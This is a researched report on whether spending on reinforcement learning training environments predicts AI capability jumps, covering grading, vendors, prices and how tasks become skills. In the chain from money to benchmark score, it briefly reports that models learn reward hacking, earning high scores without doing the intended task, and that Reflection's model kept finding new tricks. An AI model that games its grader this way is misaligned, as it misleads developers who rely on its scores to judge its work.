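# Investment in reinforcement learning environments as a leading indicator of AI capability jumps

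## What would it mean for spending to predict a capability jump?

A reinforcement learning environment, or training environment, is software in which an AI model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. It can be a copy of a code repository, a simulated spreadsheet program or a replica of a shopping site. AI developers build these environments themselves or buy them from vendors, and use the scores to train their models. Because a developer pays for practice in some kind of work before its model improves at that work, the pattern of spending might show where AI ability is about to rise sharply. Spending would then be a leading indicator, a quantity that changes before another does.

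Language models first learn by predicting text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check of the result, such as a software test or a known answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, trace the current wave to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

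### One bug, ten attempts

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes a complete training run and prints one software task in full. The task comes from DeepChem, an open-source library for machine learning in chemistry. A user had reported that after trimming a dataset from ten rows to nine, the software still gave its size as ten. The model receives this bug report, a snapshot of the repository from before the repair, and a terminal, but not the test that decides the outcome. That test is a short script that builds a ten-row dataset, removes a row and checks that the software counts nine. The script fails on the unrepaired code, and the official repair added one line.

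The model works in turns. In each turn it writes some reasoning and one command, such as searching for a function or editing a few lines, and then reads the terminal's output. When it enters the submit command, the attempt ends and the test runs. The model gets a reward of 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. Intermediate steps earn no reward, but attempts that run past ten turns receive a growing penalty.

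One score alone would not show whether an attempt was better or worse than usual, so Golubev and colleagues had the model try each task ten times and compared the attempts with one another:

advantage of an attempt = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If three of the ten attempts at the DeepChem bug pass, then, ignoring the length penalty, the average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each successful attempt therefore has an advantage of about +1.5, and each failed one about −0.65. The algorithm makes the text of successful attempts more probable and that of failed ones less probable, in proportion to their advantages, and the cycle repeats with other tasks. If all ten attempts pass, or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round, so the difficulty of tasks matters as well as their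 number.

After more than 100 such rounds, the model, an open-weight one from Alibaba, solved 39% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repository bugs, up from 11% at the start. Reinforcement learning produced only part of this gain, because a preliminary stage, in which the model imitated its own successful attempts, had already raised its score to 20%.

That run drew on 7,249 tasks. By November 2026, the AI company Reflection had trained on nearly one million tasks, with over 100 million attempts in four weeks, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

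The DeepChem example illustrates the field's vocabulary. The training environment is the repository and terminal, including the commands the model may use and what they change. The task is the bug report plus the test, or more generally a prompt and a grader. The grader, which many engineers call a "verifier", scores the attempt. In this example it is a test, but it can also be a fixed rule or a second AI model with a marking scheme. A rollout is one complete attempt, and the pass rate is the share of rollouts that the grader accepts, which is 30% in the hypothetical group of ten. Barber and Denain define these terms in roughly the same way but warn that usage varies. One replica of a spreadsheet program may hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one, so a count of environments is of little use without a count of tasks.

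### Training environments and benchmarks

The DeepChem task follows the format of SWE-bench, and an evaluator could use it to measure a finished model just as well as a developer could use it to train one. It becomes training material only when the developer uses the score to change the model's weights rather than just reporting it.

The same environment can therefore easily switch between benchmarking and training. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that appeared in May 2025, began as a benchmark. Harbor's *Motivation*, an account of the software framework that Terminal-Bench's makers built afterwards, says they were surprised to see people run reinforcement learning on the benchmark. OpenEnv's *Environments*, a public catalogue, now lists the second version of Terminal-Bench among its ready-made environments, next to others for browsing, calendars and financial questions. An employee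 of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that commercial demand for training environments outweighs demand for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one. Developers also use environments to collect successful rollouts and train a model to imitate them.

This overlap makes it harder to link spending to ability. If a developer buys tasks that closely resemble a benchmark, its score may rise without much change in how the model handles the wider domain. Developers try to keep training tasks separate from benchmarks. Reflection discarded training tasks whose text overlapped with a benchmark item by 80% or more on a measure of shared character strings, a stricter threshold than the 95% it used for duplicates within the training pool. The company concedes that this method can miss paraphrases and translations.

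### Measuring a jump in months

Because AI ability is rising in almost every domain, a capability jump here means a rise in one domain clearly above that domain's own earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a study of sudden leaps in the history of technology, describes how to measure such a departure in units of time. The measure is the time the old trend would have needed to produce the progress since the last data point, minus the time that actually passed. In its example, a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining two a year, and five years later it reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Slow progress followed by catching up does not count under this rule, because the subtraction removes the years of waiting.

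For AI, the size of a jump is most naturally measured in months of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.55 in early March 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71 seven weeks later. That gain would take 2.7 months at the trend rate but took 1.6, so the newer model was about one month ahead of the trend. But the 90% confidence interval on its score is almost six points wide, or five months of progress, so a one-month lead can't be distinguished from noise.

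Epoch AI measures a capability jump against a fitted trend line more often than against the previous model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) fits a trend line to cybersecurity scores since early 2025 and puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of it, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

Whether a model counts as a capability jump depends a good deal on which trend it is compared with. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. A hypothetical model that handles tasks four times as long as the best model of ten months earlier represents two doublings. Those would take 16 months at the older rate, which puts the model six months ahead of trend, but 9.4 months at the newer rate,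 which puts it slightly behind. AI Impacts deals with this by reserving the word "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend, as judged by a researcher.

A domain can also rise above its previous trend because the whole field has sped up. The best score on the general index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a stronger focus on reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning in general may have contributed, but it doesn't show whether spending on, say, finance environments produces a jump in finance. Answering that requires comparing domains.

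### What makes an indicator lead

Economists judge a leading indicator by its lead time, hit rate and false-alarm rate. Lead time is the interval between the first visible signal and the event. The hit rate is the share of events that came after a signal, and the false-alarm rate, as used here, is the share of signals that no event followed. Suppose spending surges in four of ten domains of AI work. Two of those four then show a jump, and a third jump occurs in a domain where spending had been flat. The hit rate is two in three and the false-alarm rate is one in two. Counting smaller surges as signals would probably catch more jumps but also produce more false alarms.

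Building permits are a familiar example. In most places, American builders need a permit before they start construction, and the Philadelphia Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, describes permit data as a leading indicator of both construction and the wider economy. The lead over construction is short. According to *Housing Starts and Building Permits*, a guide from the National Association of Home Builders, nearly half of single-family homes are started in the same month as the permit and more than 90% within two months.

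Permits also overstate how much construction follows. The Census Bureau's *New Residential Construction Data Relationships between Permits, Starts, and Completions* reports that in 2022 builders started 6.8% fewer homes than the permits covered, with a shortfall of 20.6% for apartment buildings. Some builders abandoned their projects and others changed the number of units. Part of the apartment gap arose because permit offices often file townhouses as apartments and the Bureau reclassifies them as single-family homes. Anyone who sorts training environments by domain will face the same classification problem, since a task in which a model reconciles accounts in a spreadsheet could count as finance, office work or computer use.

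The comparison with housing permits makes spending on environments look like a better predictor than it is. Most houses legally require a permit, and a public agency counts permits every month. But a model can improve without new environments, and no agency counts the ones developers buy.

How much lead time is enough depends on the response. People who want to know whether a new ability is dangerous need a test for it, and good tests take months to build. For example, the second version of Terminal-Bench came out in November 2025, six months after the first, because models were improving and, according to the release announcement (Terminal-Bench, 2025), users had found faults in the original tasks. If a test takes six months to build, a signal that arrives three months before a jump is too late. Tests do arrive late in practice. When Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on Mythos Preview in June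 2026, the best models had already nearly maxed out every benchmark it found for discovering flaws in source code.

### From money to a benchmark score

Between a budget decision and a published score lie five links, and the prediction can fail at any of them.

1. A developer commits money to a domain. Press reports may describe sums that a company has discussed, and a discussion is not a contract.
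2. Someone builds usable tasks. Reflection gathered several million candidates to arrive at its final million, and Golubev and colleagues kept 7,249 tasks out of 21,336. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain of hastily coded website replicas that are too buggy to be of use.
3. A developer trains a model on the tasks. Vendors often cannot tell whether this happens, because a customer may use an environment for testing, or leave it on the shelf.
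4. The model's ability rises. It may instead learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task's author intended. Reflection had to revise its rules against this during training, as its model kept discovering new tricks.
5. A benchmark records the rise. By the estimate of Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, after which they cannot show further gains.

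If each of the five links in this chain held four times out of five, independently of the others, spending would lead to a recorded rise in capability only about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). This figure is only an illustration, and assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, since a developer who is good at selecting tasks is likely to be good at training on them too. Even so, spending should give earlier warning but more false alarms than a signal from further along the chain, such as evidence that training has begun.

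A break at the last link differs from the others because the ability exists but nobody has measured it. Anyone judging the indicator by benchmarks would count a false alarm when the warning was correct and most needed.

### Three claims of rising strength

"Investment predicts capability" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

The weakest claim, which is close to obvious, is that investment shows where developers want progress. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories look above all for valuable, quantifiable work, and so expected a wave of environments for office work inside companies. Knowing what developers want is of some use to a regulator or a rival, but it is not enough to predict whether they will succeed.

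A stronger claim is that investment predicts which domains will improve. With the general index gaining 14 points a year, a forecaster who named domains at random would see most of them improve, so the prediction is informative only if it is more accurate than assuming each domain continues on its existing trend. It also has to account for a common cause, since domains where a program can check the results attract money and are also easier to train on, regardless of who pays.

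The strongest claim is that investment predicts where progress will exceed the trend. It is the only claim about capability jumps, and by far the hardest to establish. Spending on environments has been growing for some time, so the recent trend already includes its effects, and another year of growth may only continue that trend. A change in spending that is large for its domain is what should matter. Testing the claim therefore requires dated spending records for domains that received little money as well as those that received a lot, and an expected trend for each domain, set before the results were known.

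## Who buys and sells training environments, and for how much?

No AI developer publishes what it spends on training environments in each domain, so outsiders have to infer it from press reports, vendors' announcements, analysts' estimates and interviews. The buyers are mostly a few leading AI laboratories, which buy from start-ups that specialise in environments and from older companies that recruit people to write and label training data.

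Developers buy environments from vendors because building them is slow and laborious. Models could learn text prediction from the whole internet, but someone has to construct most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch, according to Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Copying an existing website, for example, takes a lot of routine programming. Jennifer Li of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz similarly said that the large laboratories were building environments themselves, but that the complexity of the work was pushing them towards vendors, according to Shafaq News' *AI race fuels $1B push for training environments*, a summary of a TechCrunch article.

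### The start-ups

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies founded to sell environments. Almost all were at the seed stage (the first round of outside funding), with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers.

Some vendors hire programmers abroad to rebuild the pages of sites such as DoorDash, so that a model can practise ordering food without using the real site. Others copy workplace software such as Slack or Salesforce and connect the copies, so that a model might receive a message asking for a change in the middle of a coding task. Mechanize focuses on software engineering. HUD sells tools that package an existing program, such as a browser or a spreadsheet, so that many copies can run at once during training. Most vendors keep their environments closed and sell them under exclusive contracts, but Prime Intellect publishes its own and runs a public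 hub for environments made by others.

The start-ups that raised money in 2026 mostly simulate office and professional work. Deeptune said it had built hundreds of environments for leading laboratories (Lazarus, *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A to build ‘training gyms’*, 2026). Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs and checks whether a model followed the rules and got the right result, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bespoke Labs builds whole simulated companies with code, support tickets and email (Dina, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, 2026).

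Two of the companies each specialize in one field. Halluminate has nine employees and works only on finance. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said that four of the top five American laboratories with closed models are paying customers (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Alterra Labs turns doctors' assessments of simulated patient cases into scoring rules. Its founder said that frontier laboratories are its fastest-growing group of customers (Shao, 2026, *Alterra Labs announces $12.5 million seed round*). The investment firm Oak HC/FT led both companies' funding rounds.

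Fleet copies business applications such as Salesforce and Excel. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $750 million, more than seven times its previous one.

| Company | Work simulated | Funding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Business applications | At least $50 million, under discussion | The Information |
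| Deeptune | Accounting, customer support, software operations | $43 million, March 2026 | Lazarus |
| Bespoke Labs | Long projects inside a simulated company | $40 million over two rounds, announced July 2026 | Dina |
| Halluminate | Finance | $30 million, October 2026 | Shao |
| Plato | Customer support, finance, accounting, personnel, healthcare administration | $16 million, October 2026 | Stanciuc |
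| Alterra Labs | Medicine | $12.5 million, November 2026 | Shao |

These sums total $141.5 million, excluding Fleet's unfinished round. They are what investors paid for shares in vendors, not what developers paid for environments. Investment and developer spending can be concentrated in different domains. Kourabi and Patel found that demand among developers was highest for coding environments, yet none of the companies in the table is mainly a coding vendor, except perhaps Bespoke Labs. Investors may be betting on where demand will go next, or they may think coding already has enough suppliers.

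People who work at the laboratories have also invested. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, invested in Deeptune, Jeff Dean of Google DeepMind in Bespoke Labs, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in Plato. They are in a good position to judge which environments are useful, but their personal investments don't show that their employers buy from these companies.

Revenue is a better guide to what developers spend, although start-ups usually report it as an annual rate calculated from a much shorter period. Fleet's annual rate rose from $1 million late in one year to more than $60 million in the next, according to the one unnamed person who described the funding talks to The Information. Fleet calculates this rate by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so it had taken in about $15 million in three months. One founder told Barber and Denain that contracts are often worth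 seven figures a quarter or more, so two or three large contracts could account for the whole amount. Revenue could be lower the next quarter, since developers pay for a website copy once and reuse it for later models.

Wu put Halluminate's annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures, or very roughly $50 million, based on work already delivered and paid for. Because the company sells almost entirely to laboratories and only in finance, this is about the closest public figure to a measure of spending on one domain, though it leaves out what the same laboratories spend on finance elsewhere.

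### The older data companies

The largest vendors started out supplying human labour. Scale AI, which had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, was one of the main contractors until Meta absorbed most of it. According to Kourabi and Patel, several other laboratories then largely stopped buying from Scale because they did not want Meta to see what data they requested. Surge, Mercor and Handshake, which recruit specialists such as doctors, lawyers and bankers, were among the companies that replaced Scale.

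Data companies now also sell environments. A programmer can build a copy of an accounting system, but an accountant has to set sensible tasks in it and decide how to grade the answers. "They have the guys," one founder told Barber and Denain, meaning that a large data company can staff a project faster than a lab could hire.

It is hard to tell how much of their business consists of environments. Scale AI wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved environments, according to Shao's article on Halluminate. That figure doesn't account for the size of the projects. Scale had also lost many of its laboratory customers by then, so its mix of work may differ from its competitors'.

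Mercor's figures are the largest and most recent. Its annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026, up from $1 billion a few months earlier, according to its co-chief executive Brendan Foody. In July it bought Deeptune for an undisclosed price. Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that Mercor's network of more than five million experts writes tasks and scoring guides, and Deeptune builds the software in which the tasks run. Foody had personally invested in Deeptune's March round and said a possible acquisition was the main reason.

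In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. The amount raised is more than five times the total of the completed rounds in the table, but only part of it will pay for environments. According to Riley (2026), *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, some of the money will buy shares from employees, and the company has not said how much. The rest will fund research and evaluation infrastructure, including new environments.

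Sources conflict on whether Meta still buys from Mercor. In a large data breach in March 2026, hackers took Mercor records that included details of how Meta builds its reinforcement learning systems. Foody told Lazarus in July that every frontier laboratory had expanded its business with Mercor since the breach. Foody also said that Mercor's customers included every member of the "Magnificent Seven", a group of large American technology companies that includes Meta, except Tesla. A day later, Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) reported in its headline that the breach had "cost it Meta". Perhaps Foody does not count Meta as a frontier laboratory, or Meta still buys something else from Mercor. Either way, a vendor's own customer list is weak evidence of who is buying at a given moment.

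### What an environment costs

The price of an environment depends mainly on how faithfully it copies a real website or product. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Several interviewees agreed that tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000 each. A few especially complex software engineering tasks cost $20,000.

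Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a customer pays four to five times as much if the vendor agrees not to sell the same material to anyone else.

Suppose a developer orders a faithful copy of an accounting program for $300,000 and 500 tasks at $1,000 each, for a total of $800,000. If the vendor applies the usual premium for exclusivity to the whole order, an exclusive version costs $3.2 million to $4 million. Both amounts fit the contracts that interviewees described, which were often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

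The model gets the same practice in either case. Spending in a domain could therefore rise fourfold because a developer wanted to keep competitors out, with no increase in training material. Conversely, when a vendor sells one set of tasks to several laboratories at the lower price, models at all of them may improve even though total spending is modest.

Price differences also make spending hard to compare across domains. Programmers have published millions of bugs and fixes, which a developer can turn into tasks automatically, as in the DeepChem example. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, extracted 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model, Kourabi and Patel report. At $200 to $2,000 each, buying that many from a vendor would have cost about $5 million to $49 million. No similar public record exists for company takeovers or patient treatment decisions, so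 professionals have to write many of those tasks. A dollar spent on finance probably buys fewer tasks than a dollar spent on coding, so a fair comparison would track changes in spending within each domain.

### What became of the $1 billion plan?

The most quoted figure in this market is from September 2025, when The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The claim became firmer and broader as others repeated it. Shafaq News called the discussion a "$1B push" in the headline of its summary. Çelebi (2025), in *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents*, named OpenAI and Meta alongside Anthropic as companies investing in simulated workspaces. By March 2026, Lazarus was writing that "major labs" were reportedly considering spending more than a billion dollars. All of these articles may go back to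 The Information's report, so a reader who collected them might count the same billion-dollar figure several times.

That year has ended, and there seems to be no public figure for what Anthropic spent on environments. The company disclosed its computing costs when it filed to go public in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports these costs, along with revenue and losses, but gives no separate amount for environments.

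Vendors' revenues suggest that Anthropic alone could have spent $1 billion on environments, though that would have been a large share of the market. Mercor's $2 billion a year and the roughly $1 billion that Kourabi and Patel estimated for Surge in January add up to $3 billion for all kinds of training data. If environments made up half of that, the same share as in Scale's new projects, the two companies would be selling about $1.5 billion of them a year to all customers. Smaller vendors would add perhaps a few hundred million. This is a guess about the order of magnitude, and the assumption of one half is its weakest part.

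In October 2026, the data vendor micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on data from businesses to build practice environments, according to Stanciuc. micro1 expects developers to buy these environments, so adding its planned spending to theirs would count part of the same activity twice.

Published estimates of the market's size are of little help. Lazarus quotes the research firm ResearchAndMarkets, which put the global reinforcement learning market at $11.6 billion in 2025 and expects it to exceed $90 billion by 2034. The estimate includes tools as well as environments, and it is several times the combined revenue of the main data companies, so it must cover much more than the trade described here. The forecast also implies growth of about 26% a year, which doesn't fit a trade in which Mercor doubled its revenue within months.

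### Environments and the computing bill

Even $1 billion is small next to what developers spend on computing. Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (2026) that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. In the first half of 2026 they cost $8.945 billion, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Anthropic therefore spent about $13.9 billion on them from July 2025 to June 2026, a period that overlaps with most of the year in the $1 billion plan. The full $1 billion for environments would have been roughly 7% of that.

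The 7% is probably too low as a share of development costs, because Anthropic's computing bill presumably includes running its models for customers. OpenAI's spending on research and development computing is a better comparison. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. A billion dollars would be about 5% of the 2026 figure.

A single computing contract can exceed the whole plan. SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

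But it is hard to predict from computing spending which domain will improve, since the same chips can train a model on tax returns or on chemistry. Environments are far more specific, so spending on them might be a useful indicator, but they cost so little that a developer could buy them for a new domain without noticeably changing its total spending. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a browser on a person's behalf. At $20,000 each, 300 sites would cost $6 million, or about 0.03% of the projected $19 billion.

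Spending seems to be limited by what vendors can supply rather than by a lack of money. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. Mechanize estimates that the computing for a single task costs about $2,400, which tends to be more than the task itself costs, so saving on task quality makes little sense. Several people told Barber and Denain that the hard part is producing more tasks without letting quality fall, and one founder said that only this kept the company from earning more. If that is typical, vendors' revenue reflects how much they could deliver, and demand in a new domain may rise well before revenue does.

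### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google buy

Kourabi and Patel's January 2026 analysis is the fullest public description of how individual developers buy training environments, but much of it consists of their beliefs about private companies, without supporting documents.

According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic bought from many vendors, probably more than a dozen at once. It was often the first customer of new vendors, gave them exclusive contracts and sometimes advised them on construction. Kourabi and Patel think it wanted many competing suppliers so that prices would fall and investors would bear part of the cost. To manage so many vendors, it apparently required most of them to build on specified software frameworks. Coding remained its main focus, but computer use had been a high priority for some time and its purchases in biology were growing.

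OpenAI used fewer vendors but spent more on data overall, because it was developing several kinds of product in parallel. It was also building its own team to recruit and manage experts, which would save it the vendors' margins.

Individual research teams at Google DeepMind chose which environments to buy, mostly for coding, computer use and machine learning research. Google needs fewer copies of office software than its competitors because it owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail and can see how people use them. It has also limited automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes them harder for others to copy.

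These differences affect what an outsider could learn from vendors' sales. If Anthropic decided to train on a new domain, the decision would probably show up early, as a contract with a young company that soon afterwards looks for investors. The same decision at Google might not show up in the market. Barber and Denain add that laboratories in general were moving more of this work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. A fall in sales to one laboratory could therefore mean either that it has lost interest in a domain or that it has hired its own team.

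Barber and Denain think it likely that software companies often help create tasks or environments for the laboratories they partner with, but the terms of these partnerships, including any price, are private. They cite Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe.

The number of buyers seems to have grown since January 2026. Kourabi and Patel had found vendors with one to three customers each, but by October Halluminate said it was selling to four of the top five American laboratories. If several of these laboratories are buying finance environments at the same time, any resulting improvement should appear at several companies, making it easier to distinguish from one developer's success with a new model.

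Chinese developers also buy training environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that its environments contributed a great deal to the abilities of both companies' models. They report that Chinese investors are trying to set up cheaper domestic suppliers.

Vendors are also looking for customers outside the AI industry. Mercor raised its latest round mainly to help ordinary businesses test and train models on their own work. Jai Das, whose firm Sapphire Ventures invested in the round, told Riley that frontier laboratories have been the main buyers so far but that he expects this to change as open models improve. Halluminate, by contrast, is staying with the laboratories for now. If Mercor's plan succeeds, part of its revenue will come from companies that want a model to follow their own procedures, and its growth will be a poorer guide to what the most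 advanced models are about to learn.

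## How does a training environment become a capability?

Buying training environments does not improve a model until it has been trained in them. The tasks have to test the intended skill. The model must already succeed at some of them, if only rarely, because reinforcement learning works by making rewarded behaviour more likely.

### From 450,000 code changes to 21,336 tasks

Software is the best-documented case. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes the automated pipeline that produced the 21,336 tasks from which Golubev and colleagues later chose theirs. The pipeline began with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from more than 30,000 repositories written mostly in Python. Each pull request addressed an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request.

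Simple rules removed about two-thirds of the proposed changes. A change stayed only if the project had accepted it and marked the issue as resolved, it touched no more than 15 files, and it added or altered a test. Without a test, no program could grade an attempt. About 153,400 candidates remained. The pipeline split each one into its tests, which became the grader, and the repair, which served as an answer key.

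The old software then had to run again, so a language model read each project's setup files, wrote installation instructions and corrected them when they produced errors. This worked for at least one task in only 31% of the repositories.

Finally, the pipeline ran the tests before and after applying the official repair. At least one test had to fail on the old code, since otherwise a model could earn the reward by doing nothing. Every test that failed had to pass on the repaired code, or the grader might reject a correct solution. Tests that passed beforehand had to keep passing. The tasks that passed these checks made up 14% of the candidates and less than 5% of the original changes.

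These checks show that a task has a solution, but not that the bug report contains enough information to find it. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on human judgements to estimate this. It was right about whether an issue was clear in 79% of 413 validation examples, but 80% of those examples had the same label, so always giving that label would have been about as accurate. The model was right 67% of the time about whether the tests fairly verified the repair.

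*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the pipeline that covers 20 programming languages. It started with 580,000 candidates and kept 32,079 tasks, or 5.5%. The pipeline ran each candidate's tests three times to catch inconsistent results and kept a task only if three different language models all judged the issue clear. The paper also released more than 120,000 further tasks, with problem descriptions a model wrote from the pull requests. A count of raw material is therefore a poor guide to how much of it a model can train on.

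### Comparing attempts at one task

The DeepChem example compares each attempt with the average of its group. This comparison is the core of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, uses a second model to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO uses the group's average instead. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per task than they use with other methods, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on the other attempts in its group.

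Training gives a rare success a lot of weight. If one attempt in 64 passes, its advantage is about +7.9, while each failure has an advantage of −0.13. Every token (a word or part of a word) in the successful attempt gets the same credit, including those in any useless detours.

Even so, one success doesn't establish a skill, because most versions of the algorithm limit how much a single update can raise a token's probability. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token with a 1% probability, which the usual limit allows to rise to only 1.2%. The paper loosens this limit so that the probability of unlikely tokens can rise faster.

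As in the DeepChem example, the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all pass or all fail, however much computing the group used. *DAPO* discards such groups and draws new tasks until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. This filter raised the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain among the changes the paper tested one after another.

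The filter has drawbacks, though. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes it for discarding the hardest tasks and concentrating training on those of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that, for tasks with a pass rate below one half, the filter amplifies the push away from wrong answers more than the push towards the rarer correct ones.

### When is a task too hard to learn from?

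If a model passes a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^64. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of rollouts needed to see both a success and a failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

| Pass rate | Chance of a success in 64 rollouts | Average rollouts for a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 1,000 |
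| 1% | 47% | 100 |
| 2% | 73% | 50 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 3 |

Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Another problem with a pass rate of zero is that the task may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer.

Suppose a developer buys 1,000 tasks in a new domain, and its model passes each one 0.1% of the time. With 64 rollouts per task, the model solves about 62 tasks at least once. The developer's next base model (the model before reinforcement learning) is slightly better and passes 1% of the time, so it solves about 474. Both models score close to zero on a benchmark, so they look almost the same, but the second can learn from nearly eight times as many tasks. As its pass rates rise during training, it solves more tasks and learns faster.

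Training in an environment can therefore produce no learning until the base model improves a little, after which learning starts quickly. Two developers could buy the same finance environments in the same month and see results many months apart, so the time between spending and a capability jump is hard to predict from the spending alone.

Chess experiments support the idea that the base model matters this much. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on records of human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The better a model was at predicting human moves before reinforcement learning, the higher it scored afterward, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, while those with little initial training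 gained little. A language model with one billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. Both experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones.

Developers can sometimes make hard tasks learnable without waiting for a better base model. They can mix easy and hard tasks, so that what the model learns from the easy ones helps it solve the hard ones. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with pass rates such as 0%, 5% and 30%, and discarding tasks once their pass rate reaches about 70%. *Reinforce-Ada* assigns more rollouts to harder tasks. Developers can also raise the starting pass rate by first training the model to imitate successful attempts, as Golubev and colleagues did.

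### Why checkable work comes first

Some work is much easier to check than to do. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but only moments to check. The reverse is also common. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Under Wei's "verifier's law," the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The best tasks have answers that everyone agrees on, and a program can check many attempts at once within seconds. The check should also track quality closely and, ideally, rank attempts instead of only passing or failing them. Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei also says, benchmarks that are hard to verify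 struggle to become popular.

The practical argument is more convincing. A thousand tasks with 64 rollouts each produce 64,000 attempts in a single round. At an hour per attempt, a lawyer would need about 32 working years to grade them all.

Experts can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. A competition problem is trivial to grade with an answer key, as is a programming problem with a thorough set of tests. When a task has no single right answer, such as a medical assessment, an expert can write a rubric that lists the points a good answer should contain, and a judging model can apply it. Alterra Labs' scoring rules for simulated patient cases are similar, and *Writing-Zero* (2025) extends the approach to writing.

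Rubrics can also make hard tasks easier to learn from. An attempt that meets four criteria out of ten scores higher than one that meets three, so the model can learn something from a group of attempts even if none of them is good enough. But a judging model makes mistakes and needs compute of its own. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes the trade-off between a simple check of the final result, which takes little compute but gives a weak signal, and a learned grader, which can score intermediate reasoning but takes more compute.

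This suggests that spending on tasks will have less predictable results in medicine or law than in coding. The first sign of a coming jump in a field like medicine may be a reliable way to grade the work, which need not cost much.

### What it costs to train on one task

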